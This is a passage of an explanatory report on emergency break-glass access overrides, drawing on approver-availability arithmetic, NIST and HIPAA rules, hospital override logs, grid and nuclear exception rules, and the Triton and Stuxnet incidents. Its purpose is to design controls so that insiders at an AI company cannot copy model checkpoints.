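A resiliency policy is based on the number of people who hold a permission, but not all of them will answer the phone at 3 a.m. Suppose each approver answers in time with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The probability that none of *n* approvers answers in time is then 0.3ⁿ, which is 0.81% for four approvers and 0.07% for six. If the company had 50 urgent requests a year, an engineer would get no answer about once every two and a half years with four approvers, and about once every 27 years with six. On these figures, a slightly larger pool would almost eliminate the need to override the approval rule.

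The calculation fails if one event can stop every approver from answering. The fault that halts the training run may also disable the paging service, the company chat or the sign-in system that approvers need. Let *q* be the proportion of emergencies in which this happens. The chance that nobody approves is then:

```
q + (1 − q) × 0.3ⁿ
```

The table compares the independent case with one in which a shared outage accompanies 5% of emergencies. The 5% and the 0.7 are both assumptions, and a company should replace them with figures from its own paging records.

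| Approvers | No answer, if independent | No answer, with a 5% shared outage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 33.5% |
| 2 | 9% | 13.6% |
| 4 | 0.81% | 5.8% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 5.1% |

If approvers are independent, going from four to six makes failure about eleven times less likely. With the shared outage, adding approvers barely helps, and no number of them can bring the failure rate below 5%. A second way to reach people helps more. If a printed list of telephone numbers and an approval method outside the main sign-in system work in nine out of ten such outages, the outage's contribution to the failure rate falls to 0.5%. With four approvers, the total failure rate is then about 1.3%.

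People can also become unavailable together for reasons unrelated to computers. Six approvers in one city may all be asleep, or all without power after a storm. Li and colleagues developed their policies after Hurricane Katrina, and they note that the emergency itself may keep employees from reporting to work. Their guarantee covers every possible set of *s* absent people, whether or not their absences are related, but it does not cover an event that removes more than *s*.

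An insider can deliberately cause a shared outage by disabling the paging service before asking for approval. If the company opens an override whenever no approver answers, the insider can then copy the checkpoint alone. When a request to copy a checkpoint goes unanswered, it is safer to try the second channel and then wait for an answer.

A larger pool of approvers may make it easier to find a willing accomplice. Li and colleagues prove that adding people with the same permissions as existing staff never breaks a static separation rule, but their proof concerns only how many people must take part. An insider who may choose the approver needs only one who is corrupt or whose account has been stolen. If each approver had a 1% chance of this, the chance of at least one would be 3.9% among four approvers and 5.9% among six.

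Random selection reduces the risk of collusion. Simon and Zurko report Clark and Wilson's suggestion that a company choose the people for an operation at random, so that colluders can succeed only by luck. Simon and Zurko also describe a commercial security device with two groups of authorising officers. Each day the company picked one or two officers from each group, and every transaction needed authorisation from one of the chosen officers in each. NIST similarly suggests rotating dual-authorisation duties. But if the system pages all six approvers at once, an accomplice can answer first. Paging them in random order, two every five minutes, would reach all six within 15 minutes and make that harder to arrange.

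### Dual authorisation and audited override

NIST's catalogue contains both a two-person rule and an override. AC-3(2), dual authorisation, requires two authorised people to approve privileged commands or other actions that the organisation chooses. AC-3(10), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(10) Audited Override Of Access Control Mechanisms*, allows roles chosen by the organisation to override automated access controls under conditions it also chooses, provided the system audits the override.

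The first control requires a second person before the action can go ahead. The second lets one person act alone and relies on a record of the action. Its guidance refers to other controls for deciding which events to log and producing the records, but it does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the user. Like the formal rules of Schefer-Wenzl and Strembeck, it lets the organisation decide whether the reviewer must be independent.

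Neither control lists the other as related, and their texts leave unclear whether an audited override may suspend dual authorisation. The phrase "automated access control mechanisms" is broad enough to include a two-person check that software enforces. NIST listed neither control among the changes in its minor August 2025 update to the catalogue.

The catalogue also includes narrower dual-authorisation controls for deleting backups and for moving or deleting audit records. These mainly protect against loss or tampering, not copying. A company should therefore list reading and copying checkpoints among the actions that need two people under AC-3(2), and exclude them from the override it permits under AC-3(10). The engineer on call could then restart a storage server alone at 3 a.m. but would still need an approver to copy a checkpoint from it.

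## How have hospitals used and misused emergency access?

Hospitals have used emergency overrides for long enough that researchers can measure how staff use them. When in doubt, a hospital system allows access, because a doctor who can't see the record may harm the patient, while systems for railway signalling, air traffic control and banking normally refuse it. Hystad (2014) takes this contrast from the researcher Lillian Røstad in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records. A company guarding model weights has more in common with a bank. It can learn from hospitals how people behave when offered an override, but it shouldn't offer one as readily.

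### What US law requires

The main US law on health data, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), has a Security Rule that covers electronic records. The rule requires hospitals and other covered organisations to have procedures for obtaining necessary electronic health information during an emergency (45 CFR 164.312(a)(2)(ii)). Organisations may depart from the rule's "addressable" specifications if they document good reasons, but the emergency procedure is "required" and has no such exception.

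The provision does not define an emergency or prescribe a method. In its guidance, the Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces the rule, gives the example of a disaster that cuts electrical power. In that situation, a hospital needs an emergency account or a backup copy, not a way for a clinician to override a privacy rule.

Writers on break-glass access often cite HIPAA as the source of such overrides too. Its wording is broad enough to support them when denying access would delay urgent care. But if every doctor in a hospital can already open every record, there is nothing to override, and the hospital could probably satisfy the provision with an emergency account alone. A hospital that restricts its doctors' access needs both an emergency account and an override.

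The emergency provision requires neither a reason from the user nor a review of the access. A separate part of the Security Rule requires organisations to record and examine activity in systems that hold health information, including overrides.

The department proposed a large revision of the Security Rule in January 2025. According to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*, a law firm's summary, the proposal would abolish the distinction between required and addressable specifications. This would change little for the emergency procedure, which is already required. The revision is not yet law, so the existing provision still applies. The government's regulatory agenda had projected final action for May 2026, but McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition moved the date to July 2027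 and reclassified the revision as a "long-term action". Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) notes that these dates are only projections.

### Genetic reports in Porto

The Porto hospital whose early override scheme is described in the first section later produced the most detailed published count of how staff use overrides. A 2005 Portuguese law restricts genetic information to professionals whose specialty is directly related to genetics. The hospital's ethics committee and board drew up a list of authorised users, and the record system began to enforce it in May 2009. Anyone else who tried to open a genetic report saw a warning and had to give a reason before continuing. They could choose "I belong or should belong to the authorised group", choose a statement that they needed the report urgently, or write their own reason.

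Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013), in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, compared the logs from before and after the change. The monthly rates in the table are calculated from their totals.

| | Nov 2007 – Apr 2009, no override needed | May 2009 – Dec 2012, override needed |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic reports in the system | 2,875 | 7,774 |
| Accesses by authorised users | 159 | 567 |
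| Attempts by other users | 842 | 5,608 |
| Attempts by others that went ahead | 842 | 3,071 |
| Attempts by others abandoned at the warning | – | 2,537 |
| Attempts by others, per month | 47 | 127 |
| Completed accesses by others, per month | 47 | 70 |

After the change, only about one in eleven attempts to access the reports came from the people for whom the hospital had reserved them. Either the warning was holding back many people who had no legitimate reason to read the reports, or the hospital had left most of the legitimate readers off its list.

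There is some evidence that the warning deterred outsiders. Their attempts to open genetic reports rose by a factor of 2.7, almost exactly as much as the number of reports, so staff seem to have clicked on the reports about as readily as before. But 45% of the attempts now ended at the warning. If every attempt had gone ahead, outsiders would have opened about 127 reports a month instead of 70.

An abandoned attempt does not always mean that someone went without the report, though. In 171 of the 2,537 cases the user clicked the button to decline. In the other 2,366 the user closed the browser, and Ferreira and colleagues wonder whether some of these users mistook the warning for an error and started again. A doctor who did so would add one abandoned attempt and one completed access to the totals without having been deterred. The habits of the three heaviest users fit this explanation. One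 of them abandoned 128 attempts and completed 131, in nearly equal proportions throughout the four years. Other users may have read the same results on paper or in another program, which the log could not record.

Some of the people who turned back may have needed the report, so a fall in accesses is not automatically an improvement. Hystad cites a 2008 survey by Andresen and Aasland of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers. About 5% said they had at least once left information unread that they should have read, because the system would record that they had looked.

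The reasons given for the 3,071 completed overrides suggest that the list of authorised users was too short. Users chose urgency 1,229 times and said 834 times that they belonged or should belong to the authorised group. They wrote their own reason the other 1,008 times. In 525 of these cases, users said that they were the patient's doctor and had requested the test, so the list apparently left out hundreds of doctors' requests for results they should have been able to read. In another 57, users claimed membership of the authorised group, although the menu offered that reason.

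The three heaviest users made 394 of the overrides, about one in eight, and hardly varied their reasons. One typed 124 times that they had asked for the patient's exam. Another chose membership of the group for all 131 of their overrides, and the third chose urgency 134 times. If their reasons were true, the hospital should have added them to the list in the first year, and if not, they misused the override for most of four years without anyone stopping them.

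The hospital could have checked the 124 accesses against the laboratory's record of who requested each test. The study did not include such a check, and Ferreira and colleagues asked whether anyone was reviewing the justifications, and if so, who and how. They recommended revising the list and interviewing the users. On the evidence they had, an overly narrow list probably explains most of the completed overrides. The warning probably deterred some of the users who abandoned an override, but the log isn't enough to tell how many.

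They also suggested replacing the menu with a single box where everyone must write a reason. That would remove the answer "urgent", which gives a reviewer very little information. But it would not have helped with the user who typed the same sentence 124 times, and users got through with an empty box at least six times. A reason is useful if it names something the reviewer can check, such as a test order or, on a computing cluster, an open incident number.

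### Exceptions as routine in Norway

Norwegian hospitals used their override across the whole patient record and on a much larger scale than Porto, which used its override for one sensitive type of document. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital record system and found overrides too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. They judged that auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because the log was huge and so many of the reasons given for overrides were preset or uninformative.

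Most of these overrides were unrelated to emergencies. Hystad explains that Norwegian record systems generally have two exception mechanisms. One is for real emergencies, and the sector's security code requires the hospital to follow up each use as a deviation from normal practice. The other, which the hospitals call "actualisation", is for legitimate work that the access rules didn't provide for. The record system from DIPS, Norway's largest supplier, has preset reasons for actualisation that include teaching, research, IT work, an enquiry from a relative and a consultation on another ward.

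According to Hystad, Røstad's later research at eight Norwegian hospitals found that in one month staff used actualisation, the everyday exception, 54,096 times, or 17% of all record accesses, and the emergency mechanism 67 times, or 0.07%. The two percentages cannot be shares of the same total, because the first implies about 318,000 accesses that month and the second about 96,000. If the counts are right, staff used actualisation about 800 times for each use of the emergency mechanism.

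A separate project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, found a similar pattern. According to Hystad, actualisation accounted for about 15% of the documents staff opened there, and a third of the most frequent users did not consciously choose among the reasons offered. In interviews with 17 frequent users, about half called the procedure irritating and the other half said that people get used to it. Both answers suggest that a warning can't be relied on to make people stop and think.

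Overrides were common because the ordinary rules gave access by department, while patients moved between departments. A patient might arrive with one suspected illness, turn out to have another, and see staff from three wards in a week. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Røstad's doctoral thesis, concludes that access rules should follow the process of care. Norway's national standard for patient records already leaned toward this approach. In its example, a surgeon decides that a patient should return for a check-up a year after an operation. That decision later gives the doctor who carries out the check-up access to the relevant parts of the record without an override.

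In a master's thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Magnussen and Stavik simulated access rules based on roles and rules based on treatment decisions. Under the role-based rules, a large hospital could not feasibly audit its whole override log, and checking even a few percent of the entries was a very large job. Magnussen and Stavik expected access based on treatment decisions to improve this.

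Sørlandet hospital had less success with decision-based access, which it introduced in 2012. The software could not match every user's work, and staff complained that using the exceptions so often was cumbersome, so the hospital gave people wider ordinary access than it had planned. Widening access easily reduces the number of overrides, which makes the log look better, but it also lets more people read more records. A low count is therefore reassuring only if ordinary permissions are narrow. The same is true on a cluster, where the company could eliminate overrides by giving every engineer standing access to the checkpoints.

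Software can shorten the list of record accesses that human reviewers must read. Hystad describes a pilot at Oslo University Hospital that scored about 7.3 million accesses for unusual patterns. The project had drawn up 17 suspicious patterns and tested eight. The pilot gave 150 accesses an especially high score, and department heads followed up 29 of them. Hystad does not say how many of the 29 turned out to be improper, so the pilot shows that software can make the workload manageable but not how much snooping it would catch.

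### Snooping without an override

A fair number of health workers admit to looking at records out of curiosity. In Andresen and Aasland's survey, 17.6% of respondents had at least once read patient information without a reason they considered professionally or ethically respectable. In a later survey of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital, also described by Hystad, 13.6% said they had read confidential information without a professional reason. Both figures are probably underestimates, because respondents had to admit to misconduct. When a Swedish researcher instead asked 41 staff at a university hospital about their colleagues, 40 said that colleagues did this.

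None of these surveys separates snooping by override from snooping through ordinary access. Individual cases are more informative on this point. In the following three, the records were already open to the people who read them or to the account they used.

The oldest case concerns a nurse with HIV who was treated at the Finnish public hospital where she worked. In 1992 she began to suspect that colleagues had read her record. Hospital staff had free access to the patient register, so nobody would have needed an override. The system logged only the five most recent consultations, by department, not by person, and deleted even those when the file went back to the archive. The nurse lost in the Finnish courts because there was no proof of who had looked. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights held, in *I v. Finland*, that the state had failed to protect her private life.

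In 2023 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced a $240,000 settlement with Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State. The department had investigated 23 security guards who used their own logins to look at the records of 419 people without a work-related reason. In its account, the guards used ordinary access, with no override. Unlike the Finnish hospital, Yakima Valley had records of user activity, but guards probably should not have been able to open treatment notes at all.

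In a May 2025 settlement, BayCare, a Florida health system, paid $800,000 after a patient received photographs of her printed medical records and a video of someone scrolling through them on a screen. The department traced the access to the credentials of a former non-clinical employee of an outside doctors' practice. BayCare had given the practice access to its records so that the two could care for shared patients. Again, there is no sign of an override in the department's account. The login still worked after the employee had left the practice, and it gave whoever used it an insider's access.

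These three cases show that strict controls on emergency access do little to protect records when ordinary access is broader. They cannot show that overrides are rarely misused. In a hospital where records are open to staff, a curious employee has no reason to attract attention by using an override, so cases from such hospitals will naturally involve ordinary access.

The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection's *Deficiencies in how healthcare providers control staff access to patient journal data* (2020) reports audits of eight healthcare providers. Swedish law requires a provider to analyse what each group of staff needs to see, and what the risks are, before it assigns permissions. Seven had not done this analysis, and the eighth's had some shortcomings. Seven also gave users more access than their work strictly required, and the authority fined them between SEK 2.5 million and SEK 30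 million.

The fines concerned ordinary permissions, not emergency access, but the regulator's reasoning also explains much of what happened in Porto and Norway. A hospital that hasn't worked out what access its staff need can only guess. If it grants too little, staff override the rules every day. Granting too much lets them snoop without leaving any log entry that stands out. An AI company faces the same choice when it decides which engineers may read checkpoints, but it has less excuse for guessing because it has far fewer people and files to consider.

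### Showing only part of the record

Even a justified override often reveals more than the emergency requires. A doctor treating an unconscious patient for low blood sugar needs to know about diabetes and insulin, but probably not about a pregnancy ten years ago. Yet emergency access in the DIPS system generally opens all of a patient's medical data, though each hospital can set some exceptions.

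Muslim and Grégoire (2026), in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, propose an override whose scope depends on measurements of the patient. The doctor signs in, identifies the patient by a biometric such as a fingerprint, and connects devices that measure signs like heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. Fixed rules turn the measurements into a set of emergency states, for example hypoxia or cardiac arrest. A table prepared in advance links each state to the categories of past treatment that are relevant to it. If *S* is the set of states that the measurements indicate and *E* is the table of links, the categories *L* that the override opens are:

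```
L = { l : (s, l) ∈ E for at least one s in S }
```

The system sends this list to an outside authority, along with the identities of the doctor and patient and a digital fingerprint of the measurements. If the authority accepts the request, it issues a signed, time-limited token. The record system then releases only the episodes of care labelled with a permitted category, and logs the use of the token. The patient's own consent settings do not affect the calculation, so a refusal recorded years ago cannot block treatment, but the patient also cannot use those settings to keep a relevant episode private.

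This would stop the most common kind of snooping. Someone at a desk who is curious about a neighbour or a celebrity has neither the patient's fingerprint nor any abnormal readings, and could not gain access just by choosing "urgent" from a menu. The approach also goes further than the policy language Rumpole, because the evidence determines how much the override reveals as well as whether it is allowed.

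Muslim and Grégoire tested the idea by simulating six kinds of emergency using fictional patient records. The override disclosed between 35 elements, for low blood sugar, and 110, for trauma, from a 500-element record, and between 45 and 146 from a 1,000-element record. It withheld between 78% and 95.5% of the record.

Those percentages depend on how the researchers labelled the invented data, and they acknowledge that real records may give different results. The test also measured only how much the system withheld. The researchers did not ask doctors whether it withheld something they needed, which would be the more dangerous mistake. A severe drug allergy might be recorded in the notes on an old skin complaint that nobody labelled as relevant to trauma. A patient in a psychiatric crisis might have normal readings on every device and match no emergency state, so the system would show the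 doctor nothing. A hospital adopting the design would probably want a broader override as a backup for such cases, with stricter review.

A training cluster is in some ways an easier place to try this. Its machines already report their own faults, and a company could link each type of fault to a list of the logs and settings needed to repair it, leaving checkpoints off most lists. Omitting something useful from a list would usually slow a repair rather than injure a patient. But the system would share Rumpole's weakness, because a storage engineer could crash a server to produce the evidence. The company would still need a second person to approve access to checkpoints for any fault whose list included them.

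## How do industrial plants provide for emergency control?

A hospital override usually lets a doctor read information, while an industrial plant more often needs to let an operator open a valve or stop a pump. Suppose the pressure is rising in a chemical reactor and the operator has two minutes to start the emergency cooling. If the operator mistypes the console password three times and the console locks for 15 minutes, as an office computer might, the reactor may explode before the console unlocks. Plant engineers therefore treat keeping control of the plant as more important than most security rules.

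In NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023) compare the priorities of ordinary office systems with those of operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. In an office system, the main concern is to keep data confidential and correct, and a short outage is usually tolerable. In a plant, human safety comes first, and they write that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." Protection of the process comes second, and even a momentary outage may be unacceptable.

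Many plants back up the operator with a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors and controllers that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Engineers often keep it independent of the ordinary control system, so that one failure doesn't disable both.

### Consoles that stay open

In an emergency, an operator may not have time to type a user name and password. Stouffer and colleagues therefore advise caution about putting passwords on the consoles of critical processes. Where a password would be unsafe, they suggest isolating the console physically or on the network. In practice, a plant can lock the control-room door instead of the console. Operators show a badge when they arrive for their shift and can then act immediately.

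They make similar allowances for other common security measures. A plant may leave a screen unlocked if operators must be able to respond at once, and it may log failed sign-ins and alert security staff instead of locking the account. They keep the lockout, though, for accounts and machines that the plant does not need for continuous operation, such as administrator accounts and the engineering workstations used to reprogram controllers. This distinction is sensible because an operator may have to move a valve within seconds, while staff rarely have to reprogram a controller that fast.

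For the reserve form of break-glass access, the guide recommends that plants keep copies of shared and administrator passwords in a secure place that staff can reach in an emergency. Many plant systems have no way to recover a lost password, so a missing copy could cause an outage. The guide also recommends that plants be able to cut remote connections in an emergency without disrupting operations.

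IEC 62443-3-3, an international security standard for industrial control systems, includes an override and a two-person rule as optional enhancements to its basic requirement that a system enforce each user's permissions. Enhancement 3 requires the system to let a supervisor manually override the current user's permissions for a configurable time or sequence of events. Enhancement 4 requires it to support dual approval for actions that could seriously affect the industrial process.

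The standard has four security levels, from protection against accidental misuse at level 1 to protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources at level 4. The supervisor override applies at levels 3 and 4, and dual approval only at level 4. A system that supports overrides but cannot require a second person's approval can therefore meet level 3. Both provisions specify what the system must be able to do, and the plant's owner decides when to use them.

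The standard's explanatory text advises against dual approval where safety depends on an immediate response, such as in an emergency shutdown. Even a plant at the highest level should therefore let one person stop the process. Dual approval is better suited to changing the limits at which the safety system reacts, because that change can normally wait for a colleague.

The override provision limits how long an override lasts but does not mention a reason, an alert or a review. *CIP Security Requirements*, from the open-source Civil Infrastructure Platform project, covers the matching provision in IEC 62443-4-2, the companion standard for components. The project interprets the override as a temporary increase in a normal user's privileges, which the system should record and be able to control. A plant that follows this interpretation will have a record of the override but must still assign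 someone to review it.

### Defining a grid emergency in advance

Electricity companies in North America follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, a set of security rules from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Some of the rules allow for "CIP Exceptional Circumstances", which NERC defines in its glossary. The definition has two parts. First, the situation must involve or threaten at least one of these conditions, or a similar one:

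- a risk of injury or death
- a natural disaster
- civil unrest
- an existing or imminent failure of hardware, software or equipment
- a cyber security incident that requires emergency assistance
- a response by the emergency services
- the use of a mutual assistance agreement, under which companies help each other
- a large-scale shortage of available staff

Second, the condition must affect safety or the reliability of the bulk electric system, which is essentially the high-voltage network. This test does the most to limit what qualifies, since some equipment is nearly always failing somewhere.

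ReliabilityFirst's *CIP Exceptional Circumstances* (2018), a column by a consultant at one of the regional bodies that oversee the standards, explains what the definition excludes. The inconvenience of following the rules does not qualify, so a company cannot use the exception to let a repair technician do routine air-conditioning work unescorted. Poor planning and a lack of resources do not qualify either, so a company that loses its security logs because it bought too little disk space has violated the standards.

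The company itself declares the emergency and chooses who may do so. NERC's *CIP-003-7 Supplemental Material* lists processes for declaring and responding to an emergency among the subjects that a company's security policy should address. ReliabilityFirst suggests that the policy also name who must approve the emergency's closure.

In the 2018 versions of the standards, a declaration could suspend rules in six areas:

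- security training before someone receives access
- authorisation of access, both electronic and physical
- escorting and logging of visitors
- retention of security logs
- vulnerability tests before certain new equipment goes into service
- controls on laptops and portable storage

The exception lets a company skip security training but not background checks. After a hurricane, a company may need a repair crew from elsewhere to work on a substation's control equipment at once, with no time for either. ReliabilityFirst advises companies to plan for this, accept that they will break the background-check rule, and report the violation afterwards. Before closing the exception, the company should also find and repair any security it weakened, for instance by resetting passwords it gave to the crew.

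The declaration can come before the emergency, as when a hurricane is approaching, during it, or even after it ends. Declaring it afterward makes sense for crews who were busy restoring power, but it would be a poor rule for access to secrets, because someone could take the data first and look for a qualifying emergency later.

A company must document its use of the exception. ReliabilityFirst also advises telling the regional enforcement staff about a permitted use, but this is not required. A separate standard, CIP-008-6, sets firmer deadlines for reporting cyber attacks. ReliabilityFirst's *Incident Response and Incident Management* (2020) lists them as one hour for a reportable incident, the end of the next calendar day for an attempt to compromise a covered system, and seven calendar days for updates.

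The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) recently objected to a different exception that companies could grant themselves without reporting it. Under the existing rules, a company whose equipment cannot meet certain requirements applies for approval to use an alternative. NERC proposed letting companies choose the alternative without approval. FERC (2026) approved the revised standards in March 2026 but directed NERC to write criteria for the exception, make companies report each use, and submit anonymised annual totals. It did not require approval in advance. Equipment limits are not emergencies, but the same compromise would suit emergency overrides, because it lets one person act without waiting while ensuring that somebody outside the team finds out.

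### Departing from a nuclear licence

A US nuclear plant must operate within its licence conditions and technical specifications, which set limits on things like temperature and how much safety equipment must be working. In an unforeseen accident, obeying one of those limits might be dangerous. In July 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted 5–0 to propose an emergency exception, as its *Staff Requirements* (1982) records. It published the final rule in April 1983.

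The rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a plant take reasonable action that departs from its licence in an emergency if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and if no action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. The operator must therefore look for a permitted solution first, which the grid definition does not require.

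Under 10 CFR 50.54(y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve a departure from a license condition or technical specification before anyone carries it out. According to NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft notice to plants, the decision passes to that operator's superiors if they are available. They need neither an operator's license nor the senior operator's agreement.

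An industry template for security plans had gone further and required both the emergency director and a licensed senior operator to agree. The NRC said that plants could use such a process but did not have to, which is reasonable when a delay could release radiation. But under the draft, a manager with no operator's licence could overrule the person best qualified to judge the reactor.

The plant must tell the NRC about a departure from its technical specifications as soon as practical and within one hour, under 10 CFR 50.72. It must then send a written report within 60 days, under 10 CFR 50.73. An outside body therefore learns of the override while the emergency may still be going on, and later gets enough detail to judge it.

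The grid rule lists which requirements a company may suspend in an emergency. The nuclear rule, 50.54(x), allows a departure from any licence condition or technical specification, but only when no permitted action would be adequate. A list suits emergencies that planners can foresee, such as storms. The nuclear rule works better in emergencies they can't foresee, but it depends heavily on the judgement of whoever is in charge.

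Plants cannot always declare an emergency themselves. NRC's *Specific terms and conditions of licenses*, part of a newer set of reactor rules, has a separate exception for national security emergencies. A plant can invoke it only if an act of Congress or a presidential order has established the emergency.

### The key switch in the Triton attack

In 2017, attackers used malware known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan against the safety instrumented system of an industrial facility in the Middle East. Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* describes how they gained remote access to an engineering workstation for the system and tried to reprogram its Schneider Electric Triconex controllers. Such tampering may go unnoticed until an emergency. Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident* warns that an attacker who reprograms both the ordinary control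 system and the safety system could push a plant into a dangerous state without the staff or the safety system noticing.

Each controller has a physical key switch that lets it accept a new program in the "program" position but not in the "run" position. A remote attacker can't turn the key. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, an advisory from a US government team for industrial cyber security, states that the malware needed the switch in the program position and unrestricted access to the safety network to deliver its payload.

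The switch was already in that position. In Automation World's *Transparency, Collaboration Required to Fight Cyber Threats*, Schneider Electric blames human error at the plant. Control Global's early report says only that the equipment had "allegedly" been left that way. Schneider Electric made the equipment, so it had a reason to stress the customer's mistake. But the advisory's technical finding supports its account, because the attackers could not have loaded their program with the switch set to run.

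The sources disagree about whether the attack exploited a flaw in the controller. Control Global wrote in December 2017 that the malware used no inherent vulnerability in the equipment. Automation World later reported that it exploited a software flaw in an older model. The later account is probably right, since investigators had had more time. The open switch was therefore necessary for the attack but not the only weakness.

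The attack failed because of an error in the malware. The safety system detected an anomaly and shut the process down, which led investigators to the intrusion. If the attackers had written better code, the switch might have stayed in the program position much longer without anyone questioning it.

No public account explains why someone had left the key there, so this should be described as temporary maintenance access that nobody closed, not as a misused emergency override. The design required a person to be physically present to open the access, but a mechanical key has no timer, and nothing made anyone come back to close it. Once someone had turned the key and walked away, the controller was as exposed to a remote attacker as if it had no switch.

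The advice that followed focused on making it obvious when a controller is open to reprogramming. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommended that operators' screens show an alarm whenever the switch is in the program position, and that staff remove the key and store it securely. Schneider Electric's *Triconex Models 3009 MP and TCM 4351B Security Notification* (2021) also recommends the alarm and tells customers to use the program position only while they are reprogramming. Stouffer and colleagues want staff trained to treat a controller unexpectedly left in programming mode as a warning sign.

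An alarm is an improvement because it alerts people who did not open the access themselves. But people can start to ignore it, just as the designers of the override at the hospital in Porto worried that managers would stop reading the notices. If engineers leave the switch in the program position for weeks during an upgrade, operators will get used to the alarm. The plant would then need a second limit, such as a rule that the shift supervisor must renew the permission every day.

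### The password in the Stuxnet attack

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by altering the programs on Siemens controllers. In the process, it exploited a password that Siemens had built into WinCC, its software for monitoring and operating industrial equipment.

WinCC signed in to its database with a fixed user name and password that were the same for every customer. Someone had posted the password on the internet by 2008. When the worm found a WinCC database on the network, it signed in with the password, copied itself into the database, and made the server run the copy. The infected server could then spread the worm further.

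After the discovery, Siemens told customers not to change the password, because doing so could disrupt their plants. The software itself used the password, so changing it only in the database would have cut operators' screens off from their data. In July 2010, customers therefore had to either keep a password that attackers knew or risk interrupting production by changing it.

The database password was only one of Stuxnet's ways of spreading. Stuxnet also travelled on USB drives and through flaws in Windows, and it did not need the password to change the controllers. Changing the password everywhere would have closed one route but probably would not have stopped the attack.

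Someone had turned the Triconex key, but the Siemens password had allowed access since installation. This access did not result from an emergency or maintenance job, and customers could not safely remove it. The need to keep plants running justified caution in changing the password, but it did not justify designing software that needed the same password forever. If WinCC had accepted both the old and new passwords for a short time, plants could have switched without stopping.

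Such mistakes last because plant equipment is replaced slowly and is hard to take offline. Stouffer and colleagues put its typical life at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for ordinary computers, and plants often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Stouffer and colleagues now tell plants to change all default passwords. This is easiest before the equipment enters service, when a mistake won't interrupt operations.

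### What a computing cluster can borrow

An AI company can likewise define in advance what counts as an emergency and what doesn't. Under ReliabilityFirst's reasoning, running out of disk space because nobody bought enough storage is a planning failure, and so is a night shift with only one approver. Neither should open access to model weights. Nearly every cluster outage involves a hardware or software failure, so the company also needs a second test, like the grid's, based on what the failure threatens. A rule like the nuclear condition would also help. Before using an override that exposes a checkpoint, an engineer should have to record why no repair would work without exposing it.

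The grid's exception for log retention should not apply to AI model weights. A power company that loses a few days of security logs during a hurricane can still restore power, but an AI company that loses its logs during an override may never find out whether someone copied the weights.

Physical presence is a good barrier against remote intruders. A company could make its broadest emergency access depend on a key switch in the data centre, so that someone who stole an engineer's password from abroad could not use that access. On-call engineers often work from home, however, and may be an hour's drive away. A technician at the site could turn the key while the engineer does the repair remotely, which would also bring in a second person. The switch would do little against an insider who works in the building, and it would give no protection if the key were left turned, as in the Triton case.

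A cluster can improve on the Triconex alarm. While an override is open, the system can show both the operations team and the security team who is using it, what it covers and how much time remains. Software can also close the access when the time runs out, which a mechanical key cannot do. This could interrupt a long repair, but on a cluster the interruption would usually waste some computing time and would rarely endanger anyone.

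The argument for leaving consoles open does not carry over to weights, because it depends on the danger of delay and on the kind of action the operator needs to take. An operator learns no secret by pressing an emergency stop, and neither would an engineer by halting a training run or disconnecting a cluster from the internet. A company can therefore let many people take those actions, as quickly as pressing a plant's shutdown button, without letting any of them read a checkpoint. A prankster or saboteur might stop a run needlessly, but the company could normally restart it from the last checkpoint.

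## How do infrastructure teams get in when normal access fails?

A plant operator whose console has locked can often turn the valve by hand, but engineers who run large computer networks usually work remotely, through the same network, sign-in service and approval tools as everyone else. When one of those fails, the emergency route may fail with it. This is a circular dependency, in which repairing one system requires a second system that depends on the first.

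Suppose the engineer at 3 a.m. opens the company's web page for declaring an emergency. The page requires sign-in, but the sign-in service keeps its records on the storage server that has just failed, so the engineer can't get the access needed to repair the server. Two teams created this loop by accident, through separate and sensible choices. One put its records on shared storage, and the other put a sign-in check in front of a powerful tool. The loop does no harm while everything is running, so it can go unnoticed for years.

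### Three lockouts

Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet on 4 October 2021. Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) traces the failure to the system that manages the capacity of its backbone, the network connecting its data centres. In a passage quoted by Data Center Dynamics, Santosh Janardhan, the company's head of infrastructure, explains that a maintenance command meant to assess the backbone's capacity took down all of its connections. An auditing tool should have blocked the command, but a bug stopped it from doing so.

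The fault then spread to the engineers' own tools. According to a later review of the evidence by BTW Media, Facebook's systems automatically stopped announcing the routes to its name servers, which translate names like facebook.com into network addresses. The engineers also lost their out-of-band network, a separate connection for administrators to use when the main one is down. In *FB Outage AAR I* (2021), a discussion on an outages mailing list, Ross Tajvar remarked that someone at Facebook apparently didn't know what "out-of-band" means. Another participant guessed that the engineers had no list of the backup equipment's addresses and expected the name servers to supply them. If so, a printed list would have helped a great deal.

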